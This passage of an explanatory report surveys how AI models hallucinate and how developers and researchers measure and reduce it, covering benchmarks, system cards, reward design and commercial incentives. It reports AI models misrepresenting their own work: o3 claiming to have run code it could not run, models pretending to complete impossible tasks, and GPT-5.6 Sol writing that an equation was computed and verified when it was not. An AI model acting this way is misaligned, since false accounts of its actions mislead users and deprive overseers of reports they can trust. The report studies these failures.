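| Imitation of human answers only | 27.1% | 21.1 / 26.8 | 44.7% |
| Standard recipe, with DPO for helpfulness | 50.0% | 24.6 / 35.0 | 42.3% |
| FLAME | 51.2% | 25.9 / 28.5 | 47.9% |
| Meta's chat model | 66.2% | 23.4 / 43.6 | 33.2% |

Training for helpfulness made the answers longer and added more false claims than true ones. FLAME removed most of the extra false claims, partly by giving less detail about obscure people, and its answers were no less popular with the judge. More than half of its claims still failed the check.

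In the last row, the version that Meta had released was by far the best liked and also the least accurate. This counts against the view that commercial pressure naturally produces accuracy, since a company that optimized for user preference in 2023 could make its product both more attractive and less truthful. The comparison is imperfect because Meta's chat model also differed in its training data, which the company has not published.

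Researchers were still refining this kind of training in 2026. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) applies DPO to summaries, combining several automatic scores because no single one is reliable.

### What developers said they used

The clearest public case of this research reaching a widely used model is Llama 3. Meta described the procedure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), two months after Gekhman and colleagues published their experiment. It cited their paper and adopted the principle that post-training should teach a model to recognize what it knows instead of adding new facts. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

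1. Take a passage from the pretraining data and have Llama 3 write a factual question about it.
2. Have Llama 3 answer the question several times without the passage.
3. Have Llama 3 compare the answers with the passage, and judge whether each one is correct and informative.
4. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, write a refusal to use as the training answer.

This resembles the "I don't know" experiment, but it needs no human labelers. It also tests the model that will be trained, which addresses Schulman's point that a labeler can't see what a model has learned.

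Meta did not show how much the procedure helped. The main benchmarks it listed for the finished models cover general knowledge, mathematics, code, languages, tools and long documents, but none specifically tests hallucination. A major developer had therefore adopted the idea, but its effect on users is unknown.

OpenAI had trained models to hallucinate less even earlier. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published eight months before Tian and colleagues' paper, the company collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false and used them to gather new comparisons for its reward models. For tasks based on a supplied text, it created training pairs automatically by having GPT-4 list the hallucinations in its own answer and rewrite the answer without them. Each pair consisted of the original answer and the corrected version.

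OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on its internal tests of factual accuracy, and 29 points higher at avoiding hallucinations when working from a supplied text. The factual questions covered nine categories. OpenAI designed them to be difficult for models and did not publish them. If the company chose questions partly because earlier models had failed them, the gain would look larger than on an ordinary mix of questions.

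FActScore found GPT-4 and ChatGPT about equally accurate per claim. This is compatible with OpenAI's result because the tasks were different, but it shows how much a buyer's comparison of the models would have depended on the choice of test. On TruthfulQA, OpenAI reported a large gain from post-training and only a small one from the base model, but it had not checked whether the post-training data contained TruthfulQA questions.

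Anthropic made a similar announcement when it released Claude 2.1 in November 2023. It said the model made far fewer false statements than Claude 2.0 on a private set of difficult factual questions and was more likely to admit uncertainty. Outsiders could not repeat that test either. However, SimpleQA results from OpenAI, a competitor, offer some support, because the Claude 3 models released in 2024 declined to answer between 40% and 75% of the questions.

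There is less public evidence on detection methods. Vectara sells other businesses a detector and a tool that corrects the errors the detector finds, so automatic detection has reached the market. The papers on SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy and inference-time intervention describe experiments, and companies disclose too little about their chatbots for outsiders to tell whether any of them uses these methods. SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy are also expensive to run because they generate several answers to each question, as WebGPT did with its 64 drafts.

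Inference-time intervention adds little computation, but there is some doubt about what it detects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something it has learned, and only indirectly whether the statement is true. If that is right, a well-learned falsehood would produce internal states much like those of a fact.

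## 2025: reasoning models make more errors, and GPT-5 makes fewer

On April 16, 2025, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which it said excelled at mathematics, programming and science. But according to their system card, both models gave more wrong answers than o1, an earlier reasoning model, on a test called PersonQA.

PersonQA is a set of questions about people, with answers drawn from publicly available facts. OpenAI published these scores alongside its SimpleQA scores. The "neither" columns show what remains after subtracting right and wrong answers, presumably questions the model declined to answer.

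| Model | PersonQA: right | Wrong | Neither | SimpleQA: right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 20% | 79% | 1% |

The share of wrong answers on PersonQA doubled from o1 to o3, but o3 also attempted more questions. For every hundred questions, it attempted 29 more than o1, and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. So o3 is more useful than o1 only if a wrong answer does less than 12/17, or about 0.7, as much harm as a right answer does good.

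OpenAI explained that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", and so makes more accurate and more inaccurate claims. That fits the table but doesn't explain why o3 attempted so many more questions, and OpenAI wrote that finding the cause would take more research. It had expected o4-mini to do badly because small models know less. That only partly explains the result, since a model that knows less can also decline more questions, as Claude 3 Haiku, another small model, did with three quarters of the SimpleQA questions in 2024.

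The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) doubted that the result deserved the dozens of headlines it received. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had published nothing about PersonQA beyond a short description, and the difference between o1 and o3 was much smaller on SimpleQA. His caution was reasonable at the time, but other evidence also counted against o3. Candid.Technology reported that the research lab Transluce had found o3 often described actions it had never taken, such as running Python code when it had no means of doing so. Four months later, in OpenAI's own tests of long answers, o3 made several times as many errors as GPT-4o.

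### Why training on checkable problems can reward guessing

OpenAI trains its reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning. Mathematics and programming suit this training because software can check the results. In the simplest version, a model scores one point if its final answer is right and zero otherwise. "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average. Training therefore strengthens the habit of always giving an answer.

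Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), of the University of Southern California, measured this effect in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They took three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and one of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, none with more than 8 billion weights, and trained them on about 40,000 problems, mostly from mathematics competitions. They then tested the models on questions that have no answer, each with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know.

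The team used OpenAI's o3-mini to produce such questions in bulk by editing competition problems, for example deleting a necessary condition. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, so the erased number must be 7. Without the starting number, the answer could be 7, 21, 37 or 40. A model with the usual training assumed, without giving a reason, that there were 18 numbers on the board, and answered 37.

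All four models abstained less after training. For example, one Qwen model's abstention rate on a set of unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%. The team then repeated the training with a tenth of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. The table compares the two kinds of training. The last two columns show accuracy on GSM8K, a set of answerable grade-school math problems.

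| Model | Abstained, unanswerable math: usual training | With 10% unanswerable | Abstained, unanswerable factual questions: usual training | With 10% unanswerable | Right on GSM8K: usual training | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 73% | 1% | 94% | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 90% | 9% | 99% | 90% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 75% | 1% | 70% | 83% | 79% |
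| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 1% | 16% | 35% | 80% | 80% |

For the three larger models, this was a big change with a modest loss of accuracy, although two of them also lost 7 or 8 points on a small set of harder competition problems. The smallest model hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training. The models had seldom abstained even before any of this training, so the new mix taught them a habit they had mostly lacked.

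The factual results are less impressive than they look, because a model could have scored 100% on the factual questions by refusing them all. Every one was unanswerable (for example, where all aliens are located), and the only answerable questions in the test were mathematical.

The new reward rule also doesn't reward a model for abstaining when a question is sound but the model lacks the answer. Suppose a model estimates a chance *u* that a question is faulty, and has a chance *q* of answering it correctly if it is sound. "I don't know" then earns *u* points on average, and an answer earns (1 − *u*)*q*. If *q* is 0.2, abstaining scores higher only when *u* is above one sixth. For a plainly sound question, such as where an obscure politician went to college, *u* is close to zero, so guessing still scores higher.

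These experiments used small models, and OpenAI has not disclosed how it rewarded o3, so they can't prove what went wrong with it. They do show that the proposed cause is real and can produce this kind of effect.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), published three weeks before o3's release, introduced research on the computations inside Claude. The research found a circuit that makes Claude decline to answer by default. When a question is about something Claude knows, other features suppress this circuit and let it answer. VentureBeat reports that hallucinations can occur when this mechanism misfires because the model recognizes a name but hasn't learned the fact needed to answer.

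If this is right, the riskiest questions are about people famous enough for the model to recognize but not famous enough for it to have learned the details. Rewarding answers might also weaken the default to decline, but neither study tested that. Anthropic examined Claude, not o3, and Shi and colleagues measured only their models' answers.

### How OpenAI tested GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. In ChatGPT, it combined a fast model, gpt-5-main, which replaced GPT-4o, with a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, which replaced o3. One of OpenAI's aims in training the models was to reduce factual errors, both when they browse the web and when they rely on what they have learned.

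Its main test used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing on for all four models. A language model with web access split each answer into factual claims and checked them for minor and major errors. The test is closer to what users experience than any public benchmark, but outsiders can't repeat it. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Wrong claims, share of all claims | Responses with a major error | Right claims per response | Wrong claims per response |
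|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |

OpenAI's headline figures come from this table. The rate of wrong claims was 26% lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o and 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3. Responses with a major error fell by 44% for gpt-5-main and 78% for gpt-5-thinking. Part of gpt-5-main's gain came from making fewer claims, since it also made 13% fewer correct claims per response. gpt-5-thinking made only 6% fewer correct claims and about 70% fewer wrong ones.

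To check the grader, OpenAI had people judge claims that the grader had extracted, and their judgments matched the grader's on 75% of them. When OpenAI reviewed the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch real errors that the people had missed. The 75% is hard to interpret without knowing which claims people checked. If a tenth of the claims in a sample are wrong, a grader that approves everything will agree with a perfect checker 90% of the time. So either OpenAI's sample contained many more doubtful claims than an ordinary conversation does, or the agreement was poor. This makes the absolute rates uncertain, but the comparisons between models are safer because the same grader marked all of them.

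gpt-5-thinking also hallucinated less on health questions, about an eighth as often as o3 on a set of difficult conversations. At least two physicians had approved the grading criteria.

### How much of the gain was new

OpenAI also ran prompts from FActScore and LongFact, the tests of long answers from 2023 and 2024, using o3 as a new grader to list the claims in each answer and check them on the web in batches of ten. The company reported that gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, both with and without browsing.

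OpenAI's charts behind that statement, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, show the share of claims that were wrong. LongFact has separate question sets on broad concepts and on particular objects, such as people and places.

| Model | Concepts, no browsing | Objects, no browsing | Biographies, no browsing | Concepts, browsing | Objects, browsing | Biographies, browsing |
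|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% | – | – | – |
| gpt-5-main | 0.8% | 1.3% | 6.9% | – | – | – |
| o3 | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

The comparison with o3 is accurate, but o3 made unusually many errors. Without browsing, GPT-4o got about 1% of LongFact claims wrong, slightly less than gpt-5-thinking did a year later. gpt-5-thinking beat GPT-4o only on biographies. gpt-5-main, the fast model that replaced GPT-4o, did slightly worse than GPT-4o on biographies and on objects. On this evidence, GPT-5 mostly reversed the rise in errors that came with the previous generation of reasoning models. The chart of results with browsing leaves out GPT-4o and gpt-5-main, so we can't tell whether the same was true with browsing.

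Differences as small as 1.1% versus 1.4% may only reflect mistakes by o3, which did the grading. The differences between o3 and the other models are far too large for grading mistakes to explain.

In the test on ChatGPT conversations, however, GPT-5 improved on both earlier models. With web access, 4.5% of its claims were wrong, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o and 12.7% for o3. The results differ because LongFact's questions are easy for a good model, as GPT-4o's scores show, whereas ChatGPT users ask about all sorts of subjects. GPT-5 made large progress on realistic questions with browsing, but little progress over GPT-4o in writing from memory about well-documented subjects.

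SimpleQA, which tests harder facts, supports the second half of that. Without the web, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of the questions correctly and 40% wrongly, while o3 answered 54% correctly and 46% wrongly. Nearly all of the small fall in wrong answers came from declining about 5% of the questions, which o3 had almost never done. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini changed much more, as the first section described. The one-point gain in accuracy is smaller than the change in OpenAI's figure for o3, which had risen from 49% to 54% since April, possibly because the company reports the latest version of each model.

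GPT-5 still made serious errors. A month after the launch, Futurism described a Reddit user whose conversation log showed huge mistakes in GDP figures. One user's experience is weak evidence of the error rate, but the system card gave readers reason to expect such errors. If 4.8% of responses contain a major error, someone who asks 20 factual questions a day will get about one a day, even with the better model.

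### Training on tasks that cannot be done

Transluce had noticed o3 falsely claiming to have run programs, a problem that better recall doesn't fix. OpenAI treated such claims as deception, which it defined as answers that misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions. To reduce deception, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

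Some were programming tasks with an obstacle the model could not overcome, such as no network access. Others required a web browser or another tool that OpenAI had disabled or set to return errors. In a third group, OpenAI removed something essential from the user's request, such as the image the user was asking about. This is the same idea as mixing unanswerable problems into mathematical training, but applied to AI agents.

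OpenAI then tested both models on similar tasks and repeated several of the tests in *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the card for GPT-5.2. The table gives the share of responses that OpenAI's graders or monitors classed as deceptive. OpenAI may have changed details of the tests between the two cards.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible programming tasks | 47% | 17% | 18% | 26% |
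| Broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% | 9% | 9% |
| Question about a missing image | 87% | 9% | 34% | 54% or 89% |
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% | 7.7% | 1.6% |

On the first three tests, GPT-5 improved on o3 by much more than it did on SimpleQA, but those tests closely resemble its training. The improvement was smaller on AbstentionBench, a broader test by outside researchers that consists of questions that are vague, badly posed or impossible to answer. o3 abstained in 44% of the cases where it should have, and gpt-5-thinking in 53%. GPT-5 had learned to report a broken browser or a missing picture far better than it had learned to recognize bad questions in general.

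For the figures on real conversations, OpenAI used another model to read the chains of thought and flag signs of deception. On a set of labeled examples, 81% of what this monitor flagged was deceptive, and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. The reported rates therefore include some false alarms and miss some real cases. GPT-5 did worse than o3 in one category, more often leaving out sources when its instructions required them. OpenAI found that many of these cases had no relevant source to cite.

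The gains were also fragile. Four months after GPT-5, GPT-5.2 was again answering most questions about images that weren't there. OpenAI traced part of this to prompts with strict rules about the form of the answer, such as "Only output an integer". GPT-5.2 failed 89% of the time with such rules and 54% with looser ones. It had been trained both to follow instructions and to admit failure, but it couldn't do both when a prompt allowed only a number. OpenAI considered some of the new programming failures harmless, because the model had tried to build a missing project from scratch instead of pretending that it had finished.

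Commercial customers value strict instruction-following, especially when other software has to read the output. They also want models to be honest about missing information. In this case the two conflicted, and instruction-following took priority.

### The later system cards

OpenAI continued to report on hallucinations after GPT-5, but it kept changing the test, so its figures can't be joined into one series. In December 2025 it wrote that GPT-5.2's reasoning model was on par with its predecessors in factual accuracy, or slightly better. Aigazine, reading the charts in the same system card, called it a drop of 30 to 40% and gave these rates, apparently with browsing:

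| Reasoning model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 made errors in 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of responses. By December, one figure had fallen by three quarters and the other had risen by half. An update to the model is unlikely to have caused both changes, so OpenAI had probably changed the prompts, the grader or the way it counted claims. Comparing GPT-5.2's 0.8% with o3's 12.7% would mean comparing results from two different tests.

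Without browsing, the rates were higher but fell with each release. In *GPT‑5.2*, the blogger stephenvantran (2025), citing Mashable, gives 16.8% for GPT-5, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 and 10.9% for GPT-5.2. These are probably shares of responses. If so, GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-5 without browsing but slightly worse with it.

OpenAI also reported that with browsing, GPT-5.2 got fewer than 1% of its claims wrong in each of five fields, including law. The HalluHard test by Fan and colleagues put the same model's error rate at 35.6% for claims about legal cases, even with web search. The gap is wide because HalluHard's questions are harder than those in ordinary conversations, and because it also counts claims that the cited source doesn't support. Someone asking about a parking fine would probably see an error rate closer to OpenAI's figure than a lawyer preparing a brief, whose rate would probably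 be closer to HalluHard's.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) had no hallucination test among its baseline safety evaluations. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) included one, but it used conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, instead of the representative conversations OpenAI had used before. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5's claims in this test were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims per response. Taken literally, the 23% figure means that at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, which is plausible for conversations chosen because a model had made an error in them.

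This choice of test usefully concentrates on errors that bothered someone, but the commentator thezvi noted in *GPT 5.5* that testing on existing failures should give any new model a small edge. Two equally accurate models can fail on different questions, so the newer one will look better when tested on questions the older one got wrong. Given that edge, a 3% fall in faulty responses is close to no progress on the measure that matters most to someone reading a whole answer.

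OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) again used flagged conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the error the user had flagged significantly less often. OpenAI also replayed past ChatGPT conversations with the new model and predicted that it would misrepresent finished work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5.

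False reports still occurred, and in long programming tasks inside OpenAI they could be serious. In one case GPT-5.6 Sol changed a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, when its own reasoning showed that neither had happened. The script had been given the expected result. A careful reading would not have exposed this, because the equation could have been right, so someone had to question the model and look at the code.

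Outside experts have found the newest tests harder to assess. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Fortune (2026) quoted two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who said the model's system card did not always properly explain how the company had run its evaluations. They discussed OpenAI's in-house hallucination benchmark in particular.

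## 2025 and 2026: why scoring and sales can reward guessing

When a training reward scores both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as zero, a model learns to guess. In a September 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues argued that most public tests of language models have the same flaw, and that this helps explain why hallucination persists. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) presented the argument again and added an experiment on four leading models.

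Their theory starts with pretraining, where neither test scores nor customers have had any influence yet.

### Why a pretrained model makes errors even from perfect text

The central theorem links writing true statements to recognizing them. Imagine a pile of statements. Half are true and come from the same source as the training text, and half are plausible errors picked at random. A language model can sort the pile without further training, because it gives every statement a probability. It accepts a statement as valid if the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

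error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ.

|V| is the number of valid statements. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, is a measure of calibration. It compares how often the model's own output falls among the statements it accepts with how often real text does.

Without δ the theorem would be false, because a model that always replies "I don't know" never makes an error. Its only reply is rare in real text, so δ is close to 1 and the bound allows an error rate of zero. Pretraining normally keeps δ small. If a model gave too much total probability to the statements it accepts, scaling all those probabilities down would improve its predictions, and training would make that adjustment.

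The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves the result for birthdays by considering those that never appeared in the training text. Nothing in the model depends on such a birthday, so the proof can treat the date as if it were drawn at random after training. The model can then do no better than chance at sorting true dates from false ones. Its error rate on that task is 1/2, and doubling that gives 1. A calibrated model's error rate on birthdays must therefore be at least about as high as the share of birthdays that are new to it.

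Alan Turing found a way to estimate how likely a fact is to be missing from a text, even though nobody can count the missing facts. Removing one random mention of a birthday from the training text makes that birthday new to the model if it appears nowhere else. The chance of this is the share of mentions that are one-offs. One-off birthdays therefore set the minimum error rate given in the first section. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text are one-offs, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

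The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where *s* is the share of one-offs and *N* is the number of training examples. With *s* at 20% and perfect calibration, it guarantees an error rate of only about 8% for a million examples but 19% for a billion. The bound could not be much higher, because a simple program that memorizes every fact it sees and guesses the rest has an error rate of about *s*.

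The result depends on several assumptions:

- The training text contains no errors.
- The training text consists of questions and answers in the same proportions as the questions users ask.
- Each fact is random and unrelated to the others, and there is only one way to write it.
- The model is calibrated in the sense of δ.

Real training text violates the first two assumptions, and Kalai and colleagues expect this to make errors more common. Violating the third can help the model, because many facts are partly predictable. For example, a person's name often gives a clue to their nationality, but not to their birthday.

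The bound also fails to explain models' notorious habit of inventing references. Authors publicize their work, so most book and article titles appear many times online. Kalai and colleagues suggest the cause may be how neural networks store titles, which is less reliable than a database.

Most importantly, the theorem applies to pretrained models and not to finished products, so it doesn't show that errors are unavoidable in a chatbot that a company has spent months refining. The Kalai preprint points out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic and replied "I don't know" to everything else. In a December 2025 talk, co-author Santosh Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

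### How accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it, however unlikely the guess is to be right.

A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a wrong answer costs *L* points, "I don't know" scores zero and the model has a probability *p* of being right. Answering earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) points on average, which is more than zero only if

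*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

Kalai and colleagues call the right-hand side the threshold, *t*. If *L* is 3, *t* is 3/4. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because answering earns an average of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. At 70% it should abstain, because answering earns an average of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. Penalties of 1 and 9 give thresholds of 50% and 90%. A test can create the same incentive by not penalizing errors and giving *t* points for abstaining.

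Such penalties are an old idea, used in India's engineering entrance exam and formerly in the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose two changes to how AI tests use them. One is to state the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. The right penalty depends on the situation, since a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about an elevator's capacity. If the test doesn't state the penalty, the model has no information about whether a guess is appropriate.

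They would also put these rules into the main tests of mathematics, science and programming, instead of adding more tests specifically for hallucination. To show why, they examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates chatbot replies from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets a 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets a 5 or 6.

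Ten hand-picked benchmarks are a small sample, but Google and OpenAI have both used several of them to present new models. A bigger weakness in the argument is that some are multiple-choice tests, where a random guess misleads nobody. The scoring harms users only if models that learn to guess on tests also guess in conversation. Shi and colleagues' experiments suggest that guessing can carry over to some extent, since training on solvable mathematics made small models abstain less on unanswerable word problems.

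A nonprofit, as well as commercial companies, helped create this incentive. The Center for AI Safety developed Humanity's Last Exam, one of the ten benchmarks, with the company Scale AI. The benchmark's main score is plain accuracy. It also reports calibration error, but Kalai and colleagues note that a model could get a perfect calibration score by answering every question wrongly and stating 0% confidence each time.

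### A remedy that lowers the headline score

The *Nature* experiment tested whether accuracy scoring would discourage a developer from adopting a method that reduces hallucination. The method was a simple consistency check in which a model answers a question twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise, it abstains. The team tried this with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions.

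These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro, in points per question:

| How the test scored the answers | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, rule not stated | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Errors cost one point, rule not stated | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Accuracy, rule stated | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Errors cost one point, rule stated | 0.46 | 0.55 |

The first two rows show the check's effect on Gemini. Without it, Gemini got 71 of every hundred questions right and 71 − 43 = 28 wrong, and abstained on 1. With it, Gemini got 61 right and 9 wrong, and abstained on 30. The check therefore removed 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones. That is worthwhile if you think a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, but it lowers Gemini's score on an accuracy leaderboard by ten points. Accuracy also fell for the other three models, by 3 to 13 points.

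When the model was told the rule, the check improved the score at every penalty the team tried, including zero. The result at zero is less striking because the team used a different method there. Since the instructions told the model never to abstain, it picked the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. The gain depended mostly on the penalty itself, since with a one-point penalty the check added nine points per hundred questions whether or not the model knew the rule.

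Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, better illustrate what an open rubric can do. With no rule stated, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and o4-mini got 20.6%, but GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2%. When both were instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini now attempted 62 more of every hundred questions, and got about 6 of those right and 56 wrong. It had therefore been quite good at judging when to abstain, but abstaining had lowered its accuracy score.

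### Whether models respond to a stated penalty

Changing how answers are scored will do little if models can't adjust to the new scoring. In the *Nature* experiment, models generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, and without the consistency check, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

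Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found even less response. They told 11 leading models the penalty for a wrong answer on tests of grade-school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and were wrong more than 10% of the time, even when the penalty was 100 points. At that penalty, a model should be 99% sure before it answers, and one that gets a tenth of the questions wrong loses about nine points per question on average. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that telling models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

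Other kinds of wording make a large difference. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. With a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when abstention should have risen. The models were responding to the option to abstain, and hardly at all to the threshold. A company could add a sentence like this to lower its published hallucination rate without making its model any better at recognizing its own errors.

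Training works better than instructions. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on competition mathematics, with one point for a right answer, zero for "I don't know" and a penalty for errors. Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.3% and lowered right answers by only one percentage point. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.8%, but right answers fell to about 63%. On logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 produced a model that abstained on everything.

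They also tried to train a single model to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt stated, but it responded only weakly. For now, a developer that wants a cautious model for hospitals and one that guesses more readily for homework may have to train two.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a review of the preprint, raises a deeper objection with an altered riddle. In the original, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon can't operate on his injured son because "he is my son". The surgeon is the boy's mother. In the altered version the mother dies, so the surgeon is the father, but models still treat it as a trick question and may answer that the surgeon is the boy's other mother. A model that misreads an unfamiliar problem this way isn't uncertain about its answer, so penalizing guesses won't help.

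Gemini's results give a rough idea of the size of this problem on factual questions. With the consistency check, it still answered 9% of the questions wrong, presumably making the same mistake twice in nearly all of those cases. These wrong answers amount to a third of its original errors, so better incentives could still prevent a large share of the errors.

### The commercial case for guessing

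In OpenAI's blog post about the preprint, Kalai and colleagues say that leaderboards based only on accuracy motivate developers "to build models that guess rather than hold back". When Google announced Gemini 3, for example, it gave accuracy on SimpleQA as a headline result, although the test's creators had not intended it for that. A model can also top a general ranking while guessing heavily. According to the blog Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 led Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index despite a hallucination rate of 86% on the company's AA-Omniscience test, against 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

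Customers might correct this if they preferred careful answers, but the evidence on their preferences is mixed. *Search Arena* (2025) analyzed people's choices between answers from models with web search. People preferred answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations (estimated effect 0.27) helped an answer almost as much as citations that supported its claims (0.29). Citations that contradicted the claims had no significant effect. A company that trained its model on these choices would reward it for adding citations, even irrelevant ones.

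People who ask about scientific literature seem harder to fool. *SciArena* (2025) reports that users of a similar platform clearly preferred correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges marked down answers whose citations did not match the reference list. But readers can spot that mismatch without opening a source, so the second finding shows only that people punish errors they can see.

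*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) summarizes a 2024 experiment by Kim and others in which a model's search answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure". Users' own answers became more accurate, but users had less confidence in the model and were less willing to act on what it told them. A company that judged its product by users' confidence would have removed these phrases, even though they helped users.

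*The Polite Liar* (2025) similarly argues that training on human feedback teaches models to sound sure, because raters mark down admissions of uncertainty. This is too sweeping, since OpenAI told the labelers for InstructGPT to reward humility, and the model ended up hedging too much. Raters' preferences depend partly on their instructions, which the company writes.

Many false answers cost the company nothing because nobody notices them. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns that users miss convincing errors and may stop checking altogether as models become more accurate. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) models a market in which sellers can pay for checking that lowers the chance of a hallucination, and a customer who sees one leaves for good. That gives sellers a strong reason to check, but the economic model assumes that the customer always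 sees the error.

A made-up example shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose a customer brings in $1 of profit a year, and the seller values each year's profit at 90% of the previous year's. The customer's total value is then

1 / (1 − 0.9 × (1 − *q*)),

where *q* is the yearly chance that the customer notices a serious error and leaves. If customers notice every error, halving the yearly chance of one from 10% to 5% raises a customer's value from $5.26 to $6.90, or 31%. If they notice only one error in five, the same improvement raises it from $8.47 to $9.17, or 8%. The seller has much less to gain in the second case, although the customer benefits just as much from the improvement.

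Checking also costs money. The consistency check in the *Nature* experiment calls the model three times for each question instead of once. The whole experiment, including grading, cost $2,778.56, or roughly three cents per question for each model and scoring rule. A law firm would hardly notice that expense, but it would add up for a company offering a free chatbot to many millions of users.

Competition may lead companies to strike different balances between guessing and abstaining. *Pricing AI Model Accuracy* (2025) models a market in which companies can reduce either of two types of error, and customers differ in which type they mind more. A company in this market does better by extending its lead on the type it already handles well than by fixing its weakness, because becoming more like a rival wins few new customers and forces prices down. If that is right, models that guess readily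 and models that often abstain could coexist for a long time. Buyers who need a model that abstains could then find one, but a company known for models that guess would have little reason to change.

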